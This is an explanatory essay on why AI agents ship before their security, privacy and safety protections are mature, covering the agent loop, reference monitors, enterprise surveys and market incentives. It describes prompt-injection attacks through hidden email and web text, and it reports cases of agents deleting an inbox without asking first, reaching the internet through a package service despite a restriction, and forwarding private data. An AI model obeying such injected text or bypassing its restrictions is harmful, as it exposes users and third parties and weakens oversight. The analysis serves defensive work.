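# Why AI agents are deployed before their security, privacy and safety are ready

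## What AI agents are and what their security, privacy and safety require

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program that generates text from text, pursues a user's task by calling tools in a loop. A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as read a file, open a web page or send an email. People use agents to write code, browse the web and manage their email. An agent doing this work has to read material that strangers wrote, hold private data and act through its user's accounts. Companies have released agents widely even though the protections that make web browsers and smartphones tolerably safe are missing or immature in agents.

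The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent operates in a loop, which is where the security questions start.

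### The agent loop

One example of an AI agent is an email assistant that can list, read, send and delete emails. Its user, Alice, asks it to find her unread work emails and answer any that are urgent.

The model itself cannot open a mailbox. That job falls to the harness, the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and an email assistant can run on the same one:

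1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and Alice's request.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. Here it requests a list of unread messages.
3. The harness runs the call against the mailbox and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which requests the text of one message, and the cycle repeats. At some point the model requests a reply, and a real email goes out.
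5. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call in it, such as a note to Alice that two urgent emails now have answers.

An agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, and each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous one. By the end, the prompt combines text from Alice, the developer and everyone who wrote to Alice in one long sequence. Codex gives each item a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, but this label only influences the model. A prompt injection is text in an email, page or tool output that the model treats as an instruction, although its user never gave it. Prompt injection is hard to fix because the model takes in instructions and data as a single stream.

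In this loop, the model only outputs a request and other software carries it out, so developers can add a check between the two steps. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents "hooks" in its agent toolkit that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs.

### Three ways the assistant can fail

Suppose a stranger sends Alice an email with hidden text that tells her assistant to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The assistant reads the email and complies. This is a security failure. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), whose vocabulary the field still uses, defined security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. It sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Forwarding the messages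 is an unauthorised release, although the stranger never logged in to anything and the assistant acted with Alice's own authority. Attackers already write such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

Now suppose Alice asks the assistant to settle a lunch order with a caterer, who asks about dietary needs. The assistant finds a letter from Alice's doctor and passes on the rest of her diagnosis along with her nut allergy, though the caterer only needs to know about the allergy. This is a privacy failure, even though nobody attacked the assistant and it was right to write to the caterer. Saltzer and Schroeder define privacy as a person's ability to decide whether, when and to whom their personal information is released.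 *AirGapAgent* (2024) applies a later theory, contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that suit the setting. Whether a flow is suitable depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. An agent that books a restaurant table may give a name, a phone number and an allergy, but should withhold other health conditions.

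*Capable but Careless* (2026) records a real output similar to the caterer case. An agent running on GPT-5.4 was asked to write a description for a brunch event that summarised the user's to-do list and included a guest's name and a time. It copied in every item on the list, including a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. The test request was deliberately ambiguous, so the example does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that an agent can share information when it is unclear whether it should.

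In the third case, the assistant is halfway through Alice's urgent mail when it deletes a folder of old contracts that she still needs. She never mentioned the folder, and no email contained an instruction to touch it. This is a safety failure, which *AgentAuditor* (2025) describes as unintended harmful behaviour that arises from within the agent, through flawed design or limited awareness of risk. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that something similar happened to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, whose agent deleted her inbox despite instructions to ask first.

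Safety problems arise by accident and security problems from deliberate attack, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates this with the checksum, a short number that a sender computes from a message and attaches so that the receiver can detect accidental corruption. A checksum doesn't stop someone who alters the message deliberately, because they can compute a new one. Similarly, an error that the assistant makes on one message in ten thousand may be tolerable until an attacker finds that message and sends it.

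A single incident can fall under more than one of security, privacy and safety. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of live agents with email accounts, reports that one agent refused when someone other than its owner asked for the social security number in an email. When the person asked it to forward the whole email instead, the agent sent everything, including bank account and medical details. This was a security failure because the person had no right to the data, but it also harmed someone's privacy, and the agent's poor judgement allowed it to happen.

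### The standard security architecture

Computer security has an established way of building reliable systems from untrusted parts, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe. Requests from an untrusted component cross a security boundary, where a reference monitor checks each one against a policy, the written rules about what is allowed, and approves or refuses it. The trusted computing base is everything, including the monitor, that must work correctly under attack for the security to hold. On an ordinary computer, the applications are untrusted, the core of the operating system is trusted, and the policy might list which users may read or change which files.

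The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor for agents, repeats these classic conditions. Size matters because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, an error that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use. Someone has to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which nobody can do if the mechanism is very large.

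*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as untrusted, along with most tools and their outputs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to an office worker at a computer. The operating system should stay secure even if a phishing email deceives the worker. *Kairos* draws a wider boundary around the model, its tools, its memory and any program it starts, and checks only the effects that leave that boundary. An outgoing email therefore gets the same check whether the agent sent it with the mail tool or with a script it wrote. This design requires trusting the isolation layer and the host machine, and assuming that the company supplying the model is not working with the attacker.

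Three principles govern how these parts work together.

**Least privilege** means that a component gets only the permissions its present task needs. An assistant that answers urgent mail, for example, should not have permission to delete folders. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents or errors, so it serves safety as much as security. They paired it with a rule that the system denies by default anything its rules do not mention.

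**Complete mediation** means that the monitor checks every request and none can bypass it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident at OpenAI in which mediation was incomplete. Agents in internal training and evaluation runs had no direct access to the internet, but a shared service for fetching software packages did, and the agents used it to make requests that the restriction should have stopped.

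**Secure information flow** concerns what happens to information after a component has properly received it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and gave the example of a tax adviser, who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Similarly, Alice's assistant may read the doctor's letter and write to the caterer, but it must not include the letter's contents in what it writes.

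### One request, step by step

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) built a working prototype of this architecture, called Conseca, and tried it on an agent with file and email tools. One of their examples is Alice's request above.

Before the agent opens any email, a separate language model writes a policy for the task. It receives Alice's request, the tools' documentation, and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as usernames and email addresses. It does not receive the body of any email, so a stranger's email cannot influence the policy. The policy allows the agent to send an email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at her workplace, and the subject line contains "urgent". It forbids deleting any email.

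The agent then starts its loop and reads the unread messages, including the stranger's. Suppose the hidden text works, and the model requests an email that would send Alice's private correspondence to an outside address. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, compares the arguments of the call with the policy. The policy doesn't allow the recipient, so the code refuses the call and returns the reason to the model, which can propose something else. After ten failures in a row, the agent gives up. The code would also refuse a request to delete the contracts folder, whatever had caused the request.

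Tsai and Bagdasarian ran the agent five times on each of 20 tasks. It completed 14 on average with no policy and 12 with Conseca. Under a fixed rule against all changes it completed none, because every task required writing something. They also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when its user had only asked it to sort mail, while Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one that told the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small set of synthetic tasks and a model that is now old, and the single planted email did not test Conseca against an attacker who studies the policy and adapts.

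The policy itself has gaps that such an attacker would look for. Anyone with a workplace address satisfies the recipient rule, including an intruder who has taken over a colleague's account. A more basic problem is that the policy has to allow an email to the caterer if Alice asks for one. Its rules cover the sender, recipient and subject line but don't limit what the body reveals, so an email disclosing her diagnosis would pass every check.

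### Where agents fit badly

A conventional program handles an outsider's message using logic that a programmer fixed beforehand. In an AI agent, a model decides what to do next based on what it reads, and some of that text can come from an attacker, who can use it to manipulate the model's decisions. A second model added as a monitor can be fooled in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor which correctly refuses 99% of improper requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and an attacker can keep trying. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training models to resist prompt injection helps, but argues that security should not depend on that alone.

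The other misfit concerns the policy. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can say in advance which permissions it needs, but an agent's job isn't known until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user wants to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change while the agent's context already holds text from outsiders. Clearing the context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

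In Conseca, a model that sees only trusted material writes the policy, an approach whose limit Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If Alice says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model cannot determine which actions to allow without reading the email. If it does read the email, anyone who can write to Alice in her manager's name can influence the policy. A strict monitor does not solve this problem. *Agenra* (2026), a system whose central checks are backed by mathematical proofs, still cannot enforce a rule that its policy lacks, and it will approve the wrong recipient if a compromised address book supplies one.

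How well a monitor can check an agent's actions also depends on where the check is placed. A call to a mail tool has a recipient field that code can inspect. If the agent uses a webmail page through clicks and keystrokes instead, the monitor has very little to compare with a rule about recipients. Research systems have tried checking the web requests that the clicks produce, where the meaning is easier to recover. Products also have simpler gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach, covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

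### The lag

The lag is the time between an agent product's wide release and when it comes with adequate protections by default. A product is widely released when the general public or ordinary business customers can use it, not only invited testers. "By default" follows the principle that Christodorescu and colleagues call secure by default, which means that a new installation is secure unless its user changes the settings, and most users never do.

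"Adequate" is harder to define. A fair test is whether the email assistant, on its default settings, can prevent the three failures or keep the damage small when the attacker knows how it works. This allows for some flaws, since every browser and phone has them. The assistant must also still answer Alice's mail. Otherwise an agent could pass without being useful, like the one that could change nothing and finished no tasks.

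A product on general release counts as evidence for the lag if its protection is missing, covers only some of its tools or is off until the user switches it on. The Codex sandbox, as Bolin described it in January 2026, covers only some of the product's tools, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the operating-system sandbox in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as optional. Both products have other safeguards, so neither fact alone proves the lag. Statements from industry and government also suggest it. The Frontier Model Forum writes that agent development and deployment is advancing rapidly "as security solutions strive to keep pace", and it lists permissions that adjust to the task among the open research questions. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote in January that organisations "have begun to implement" controls such as least privilege.

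Some evidence would count against the claim that agents are deployed before they are ready. One example would be a widely used agent that had a check on every action from its first release and withstood attacks by independent testers. Another would be a company's decision to withhold a risky ability, such as sending mail to unknown addresses, until a working control existed. A long record of heavy use with little harm would also count, provided that someone was in a position to notice the harm. If an agent tells a caterer too much about its user, for example, the caterer may never mention it.

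A successful attack does not by itself show that an agent was deployed before it was ready, because attackers also succeed against mature platforms. Stronger evidence is a default configuration that should have stopped the attack but had no means to. A research prototype does not end the lag between deployment and readiness until its protection reaches the products people use. The lag can also end sooner for some risks than for others. A rule about recipients could stop an agent from emailing private data to a stranger years before there is a dependable way to keep a medical diagnosis out of an email to a permitted recipient, such as a caterer.

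## Why companies release agents before the defences are ready

Many companies know they are deploying AI too early. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 62% of 1,100 surveyed IT and security decision-makers agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Ignorance of the risk therefore can't fully explain early releases. Much of the reason is who gains from them and who bears the losses when something goes wrong. This is an old problem in software, and a few features of agents make it worse.

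### How many firms use agents, and how many control them

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on using AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, a stage beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. Respondents could answer yes if only one business function had reached that stage, so the figures don't mean that agents run throughout 40% of large firms.

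Microsoft, which sells tools for building and controlling agents, reported in *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) that more than 80% of the 500 largest American companies use agents built with tools that need little or no programming. The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage records for November 2025. Microsoft counted an agent as active if it was in production and had run by itself or dealt with a user at least once in 28 days, so a company would be included even if only one employee had used one agent once.

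Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a report that also promotes the company's agent-management product, Agent 365, presents this number alongside the finding that only 47% of organisations were putting specific security controls on generative AI. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. The 47% comes from Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), for which the research firm Hypothesis Group questioned more than 1,700 data security professionals in ten countries in mid-2025. The sample was not the Fortune 500, and the question concerned controls on employees' use of generative AI, such as blocking uploads of sensitive data. A company could have those controls and still let its agents make any tool call. The 47% was also an increase from 39% the year before.

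Cisco, which sells networking and security products, wrote in a blog post introducing its 2026 security report that 83% of the organisations it surveyed had planned to deploy agents, while only 29% felt ready to do so securely. The 83% matches a survey of 8,000 senior IT and business leaders that Cisco (2025) published in October. In that survey, however, 31% of organisations were fully equipped to control and secure agents, and 29% had integrated AI into their security and identity systems. The blog post may have mislabelled the 29% or taken it from a different question. Roughly three in ten organisations considered themselves ready on either figure, but the 83% measures plans to deploy agents, not actual use.

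Gravitee sells software for managing agents. Its report *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) compares answers from 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain in October 2026 with answers to the same questions in April. In those six months, the share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16%, while the share of agents that were monitored and secured went from 56% to 57%. At those rates, a firm that grew from 100 agents to 200 would go from 44 unprotected agents to 86. Only 6% of respondents could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour.

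Figures for incidents vary much more. Gravitee found that 52% of respondents had had an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the analyst firm EMA. NDTV Profit's *92% Of Indian Companies Faced AI Agent Security Incident Last Year* describes a survey of 500 security leaders by ServiceNow, which sells agents. The results probably differ so much because the surveys counted different things as incidents and questioned different people. A firm also has to monitor its agents to notice incidents, which may be why financial companies had both the strongest controls and the most incidents in Gravitee's survey. ServiceNow's more useful finding is that only 30% of the Indian organisations had automated checks that stop an agent from going live before it has passed a security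 assessment.

Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the gap they measure, so they have a reason to ask questions that make it look large. Even so, their surveys fairly consistently find a gap. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw shortcomings in how they approve and control it. Low readiness figures still call for some caution, because a company without a control designed for agents may have some protection from its ordinary access rules and network monitoring. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, found that the 300 or so security professionals he and his co-author surveyed most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security.

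None of these surveys measured how many individual people use agents. Microsoft claims that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents at work, but it surveyed the same data security professionals, not the employees themselves.

### What developers disclose about safety testing

Surveys would be less necessary if developers published their safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, published in February 2026, shows how little they publish. It covers 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025 and could do general tasks with limited supervision. Each also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or otherwise significant developer. The researchers used public documents to fill in 45 fields of information about each agent and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries.

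Eight of the index's fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found nothing public for 135 of these 240 entries (56%), compared with 17% of entries in the whole index. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on risks and tests) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

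Companies disclosed less about the safety of some of the agents that act with the least supervision. For browser agents, which mostly carry out a task without pausing for the user, 60% of safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, is among the most autonomous in the index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party test of it, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection.

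A blank entry means only that the researchers found no public document. They did not test any agents, and developers gave substantive comments on just four of the 30 entries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a news release about the index, describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. The method does not support that claim, since some developers may have no evidence to withhold, and a buyer cannot tell which is the case.

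### The advantage of arriving first

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause insecure software at least as much as bad technology does. He pointed to three features of information technology markets. First, a product's value to each user often depends on how many others use it. Second, the first copy is expensive to make, but further copies cost almost nothing. Third, switching to a competitor is costly once customers have learned a product and bought other things that work with it.

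Each of these favours the largest supplier, so a market tends to end up with one or two dominant firms. A company that arrives six months late with a safer product may find that a competitor already dominates. Anderson used this to explain what people called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought the approach was perfectly rational in such a market, though some critics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

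Software companies also have to win over other developers, whose applications make a platform worth using. Strict security makes those developers' work harder, so a company launching a platform has a reason to leave it out or make it easy to bypass. Companies that sell tools for building agents have the same incentive. Staufer and colleagues found that agent-building tools from Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI generally offered guardrails as optional modules and gave little information about built-in protection. A customer can therefore get a first agent working without the guardrails.

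Agents are less certain to produce the lock-in that Windows did. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and nine let customers choose between models from different suppliers. Both make switching easier, but an agent that has stored a user's preferences, account connections and working history is troublesome to replace. Developers have to act before they know how strong the lock-in will be. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents had launched or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025, so any developer that paused in that period would have seen many competitors go ahead.

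### Who pays when an agent fails

One of Anderson's examples of a bad incentive concerns cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money where it helped.

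The victim may also be someone who never dealt with the company. In 2000, attackers took over large numbers of private computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might pay $100 for software to protect their own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. Similarly, an email agent that forwards Alice's mailbox to a stranger exposes the secrets of people who wrote to her, none of whom chose the agent or agreed to its terms.

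A small calculation shows how this affects a release date. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a vendor has a browser agent ready to sell, and a control that would contain most attacks needs another six months of work. If the vendor ships now, the incidents that the control would have prevented will cost everyone together an expected $100 million. Call this amount *L*. The vendor bears only a share of it, *s*, through refunds, legal claims and lost reputation. Waiting would cost the vendor some amount of revenue, *R*. A vendor that cares only about its own money ships now if

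*R* > *s* × *L*.

Suppose a vendor delays an agent's release by six months and misses $10 million in sales. If customers who choose a rival in the meantime tend to stay there, the vendor also loses $30 million in later sales, bringing the cost of the delay to $40 million.

| Vendor's share of the losses | Vendor's expected loss if it ships now | Decision if waiting costs $10 million | Decision if waiting costs $40 million |
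|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | Ship | Ship |
| 20% | $20 million | Wait | Ship |
| 40% | $40 million | Wait | Either |
| 60% | $60 million | Wait | Wait |

The vendor ships early when its share of the damage, *s*, is below *R*/*L*, which is 10% without lock-in and 40% with it. At a share of 20%, the vendor ships early only if there is lock-in. The expected damage to everyone is $100 million in every row, and the technology is the same. With lock-in, a law or contract that raised the vendor's share from 20% to 60% would delay the release without any advance in security research.

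Competition can also lead even a vendor that cares about the public to conclude that delaying its own agent would achieve little. If its customers buy a rival's equally exposed agent instead, much of the damage happens anyway.

The value of *s* is hard to estimate, but it is probably low for many agents. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Help Net Security that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that switched an agent on responsible for what it does. "The vendor is never the answer", he said. This is one executive's reading of the law, and it may not hold everywhere, but product design also suggests that *s* is low. Staufer and colleagues found that agent-building platforms often left guardrails to their business customers, who cannot inspect the underlying model. The platform cannot foresee every way a customer will use an agent.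 When something goes wrong, each can reasonably say that part of the problem was outside its control.

Responsibility is just as unclear inside the organisations that deploy agents. Fewer than one in ten respondents to Gravitee's survey said their organisation had a named person formally accountable for what its agents do. A manager who gets credit for launching an agent and won't have to answer for its mistakes faces the same choice as the vendor in the example when *s* is very small.

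### Buyers who cannot judge security

Vendors would still have a reason to wait if customers paid more for a secure agent, but customers would have to be able to recognise one. To explain what happens when they can't, Anderson borrowed from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the chances are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on offer. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

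Buyers can't easily judge how an agent behaves under attack. They can see in an afternoon whether it books the right flight, but it takes skilled testers and a lot of time to find out whether a hidden instruction on a web page could make it send the buyer's files to someone else. The result may also change with the next model update. Careless vendors can make the same promises as careful ones, so careful vendors have trouble charging for the extra work. This gives them a strong reason to spend the money on features that customers can see.

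Even organisations that already run agents have trouble judging them. In the survey that Help Net Security reported, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Independent testing is the usual remedy for a market in lemons, but Anderson warned that its reliability depends on who pays. Under the Orange Book, an American government standard for secure computers, the government evaluated products it was going to rely on. Under the Common Criteria, a later international scheme, vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the evaluations, which encouraged them to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. The scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson had worked on.

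Agent vendors use certificates more readily than they publish test results. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages security in general. HubSpot, which sells agents for marketing and sales work, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its product but published neither the method nor the results, so buyers learn little more than that a test took place.

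The market for agents has not completely become a market for lemons. The index had information on all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, and the large AI companies generally published the most. They have reputations to protect and corporate customers whose security teams ask questions. But most products in the index run on these companies' models, and buyers may assume that an agent is well tested if its model is. A smaller vendor can then benefit from the model maker's reputation without testing its own tools and permissions.

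### Windows from 1995 to 2004

Microsoft went through this cycle with Windows. It released Windows 95 in August 1995 for personal computers that mostly had a single user and often no internet connection. Any program on these computers could read or change nearly any file. Windows NT, the version for businesses, had access controls, but Anderson noted that they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with an administrator's full powers or needed equally dangerous services. Microsoft needed those applications to attract users, and placing tight limits on their developers would have made the platform less appealing.

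Microsoft gave security more priority once the losses grew. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread between computers running Microsoft software without anyone having to open a file. The analyst firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Gates told employees in a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing" to choose security when it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft halted much of its Windows development for about two months so that engineers could take security training and review existing code.

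Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, caused widespread disruption in 2003. Microsoft did not turn on the Windows firewall by default until August 2004, with the second major update to Windows XP. The memo had come about six and a half years after Windows 95, and the default firewall came nine years after it.

By then, both sides of the inequality had changed. Worms that shut down corporate networks gave large customers a reason to threaten to leave, which raised Microsoft's share of the losses. Microsoft had also won the desktop market, so it would lose fewer customers by delaying its next version than it would have in 1995. This sequence fits Anderson's account well, although one company's history isn't enough to establish which change mattered more.

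Agents could improve faster than Windows did, because vendors run much of the software on their own servers and can update it for everyone at once. In 2003, many Windows users had not installed available patches. But the engineering problem may be harder for agents, because nobody yet has a complete method for making a language model ignore instructions from the wrong person. Microsoft knew how to build a firewall and separate one user's files from another's long before Windows did so by default.

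### What agents add to the old incentives

An agent becomes more useful as it gets more access. An agent that isn't logged in to any website can compare flight prices, but it can't book a flight with Alice's airline account or find her travel dates in her email. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the generality that makes browser agents useful also broadens the risks, because an agent may encounter hostile text almost anywhere and can do much of what its user can do. OpenAI recommends logged-out mode for tasks that don't need an account.

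The risk of data theft can grow faster than the number of connections an agent has. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a place to plant text that the agent will read, private data that the agent can reach, and a way for the agent to send that data out. An agent with one of each offers one route, and an agent with four of each offers 64 (4 × 4 × 4), even though the user made each connection for an ordinary purpose. A vendor deciding what to restrict has to weigh this risk, which most customers will never see, against a loss of usefulness that all of them will notice.

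Organisations that deploy agents make the same choice. Most respondents in the survey reported by Help Net Security thought it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every possible attack. Yet only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Nandakumara thinks this is because it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to interrupt the work that made it useful. He says organisations plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products for limiting access within networks, so he has an interest in this explanation, but it fits the survey answers.

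Another cause is habit. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied to AI the idea of the normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed and seven people died. Rehberger argues that companies are coming to trust the unreliable output of language models in the same way, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security.

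A record without incidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without an incident, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per task, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would mean about 30 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. If no attacker has targeted the agent yet, those 1,000 tasks provide almost no evidence of how it would behave under attack, and its success makes it a more attractive target.

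Survey answers partly support Rehberger's argument. Seventy per cent of the 1,100 decision-makers said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, although three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in that time. Better models could also explain why firms have relaxed their approval rules. Growing complacency doesn't fully explain Gravitee's results either, since the share of respondents who felt very prepared for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29% in six months. People can feel less secure and still expand their use of agents if their competitors are doing so.

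Finally, vendors are selling agents with a weakness they don't expect to remove entirely. In October 2025, OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that several security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a document or link could manipulate it. On 22 December, OpenAI announced a security update and wrote that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is, like scams and social engineering, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

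OpenAI's candour is useful to buyers, and its statement is not in itself an admission of recklessness. Email has never been free of fraud either, and a company that waited for a perfect defence would never release anything. In terms of the inequality, if waiting prevents no losses, *L* is zero and there is no reason to wait. However, a vendor could hold back particular abilities until it could reliably limit the damage, even if the model could still be deceived. When OpenAI published its post, Atlas was designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI also advised users to review each request carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action their emails need. This leaves part of the defence to users, and that broad instruction is close to what many people want an email agent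 for.

### Whether some lag is efficient

Releasing agents early arguably does more good than harm, because users get the benefits sooner and developers learn which failures happen in practice instead of guessing. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it describes a "well-worn path to stronger protection" that consists of continuously testing real systems, reacting to failures and shipping fixes. Developers can observe real attackers only once there is something to attack, and OpenAI says it can study the techniques of the attackers it observes and use them to improve its defences.

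The invented example can also include benefits to users. Suppose all vendors waited six months, so that none lost customers to another, and the delay cost the vendor its $10 million of sales and users $50 million of benefits beyond what they pay. Waiting would then cost $60 million in total and prevent $100 million of damage, so it would be better overall. If early use also taught developers how to prevent $50 million of later damage, waiting would cost $110 million and early release would be better. The dispute is largely about how much later damage developers could prevent by learning from early use.

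How much wide release helps to find failures probably depends on the kind of failure. Suppose an accident happens once in a million tasks. If a thousand invited testers each ran 100 tasks, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them would see it. A million users running 100 tasks each would see it about 100 times. Wide release is therefore a good way to discover rare accidents. It is less necessary for finding weaknesses that attackers could exploit, because skilled testers can search for them deliberately, as attackers do, without putting a million customers at risk.

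OpenAI's own account of Atlas supports this distinction. The company trained a language model to search for prompt injections by trying them in a simulator, studying how the agent responded and improving the next attempt. The model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI describes this as a way to find attacks before criminals use them, and it used the results to train a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. Finding attacks this way doesn't obviously require the product to be released. OpenAI does not explain in its post why it could not have found the attacks that prompted the December update before the October launch, although it says it had been working on defences long before then.

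Internal testing will still miss flaws. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which leaves only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions give the lower figures, which strengthen his point. When a product has so many flaws, more testing, before or after release, is a slow way for the defender to gain an advantage. Anderson thought it more promising to remove a whole class of bugs at once, or to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check. Those fixes depend on design, and a vendor can do much of that work before it has any customers.

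Learning from use also requires someone to notice the failure and act on it. In Gravitee's survey, only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. More than half had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, but 17% changed nothing afterwards. Where this happens, an early release harms people and gives developers little of the knowledge that was supposed to justify it. The lessons may also stay within one company, since few developers publish their safety results.

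Better records could settle much of the disagreement. For each serious flaw, a vendor could disclose whether its own testers, outside researchers or a real incident revealed it, and how long it had been in the product. The case for early release would be much stronger if most flaws appeared only when large numbers of people used the product normally. If invited testers could have found most of them, vendors could have learned the same things from a limited release, with less harm. Researchers would also need to know whether harm per million tasks falls after release, and whether it falls faster than in similar products that start with fewer permissions and add them gradually. A vendor could run that comparison by giving new abilities to randomly chosen groups of users at different times.

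The records would also have to show who bore the losses. A vendor may learn where its defences are weak from incidents that expose people's private messages. Early release could be unfair to those people, some of whom may never have used an agent, even if it did more good than harm overall.

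## Instructions mixed with data: from SQL injection to prompt injection

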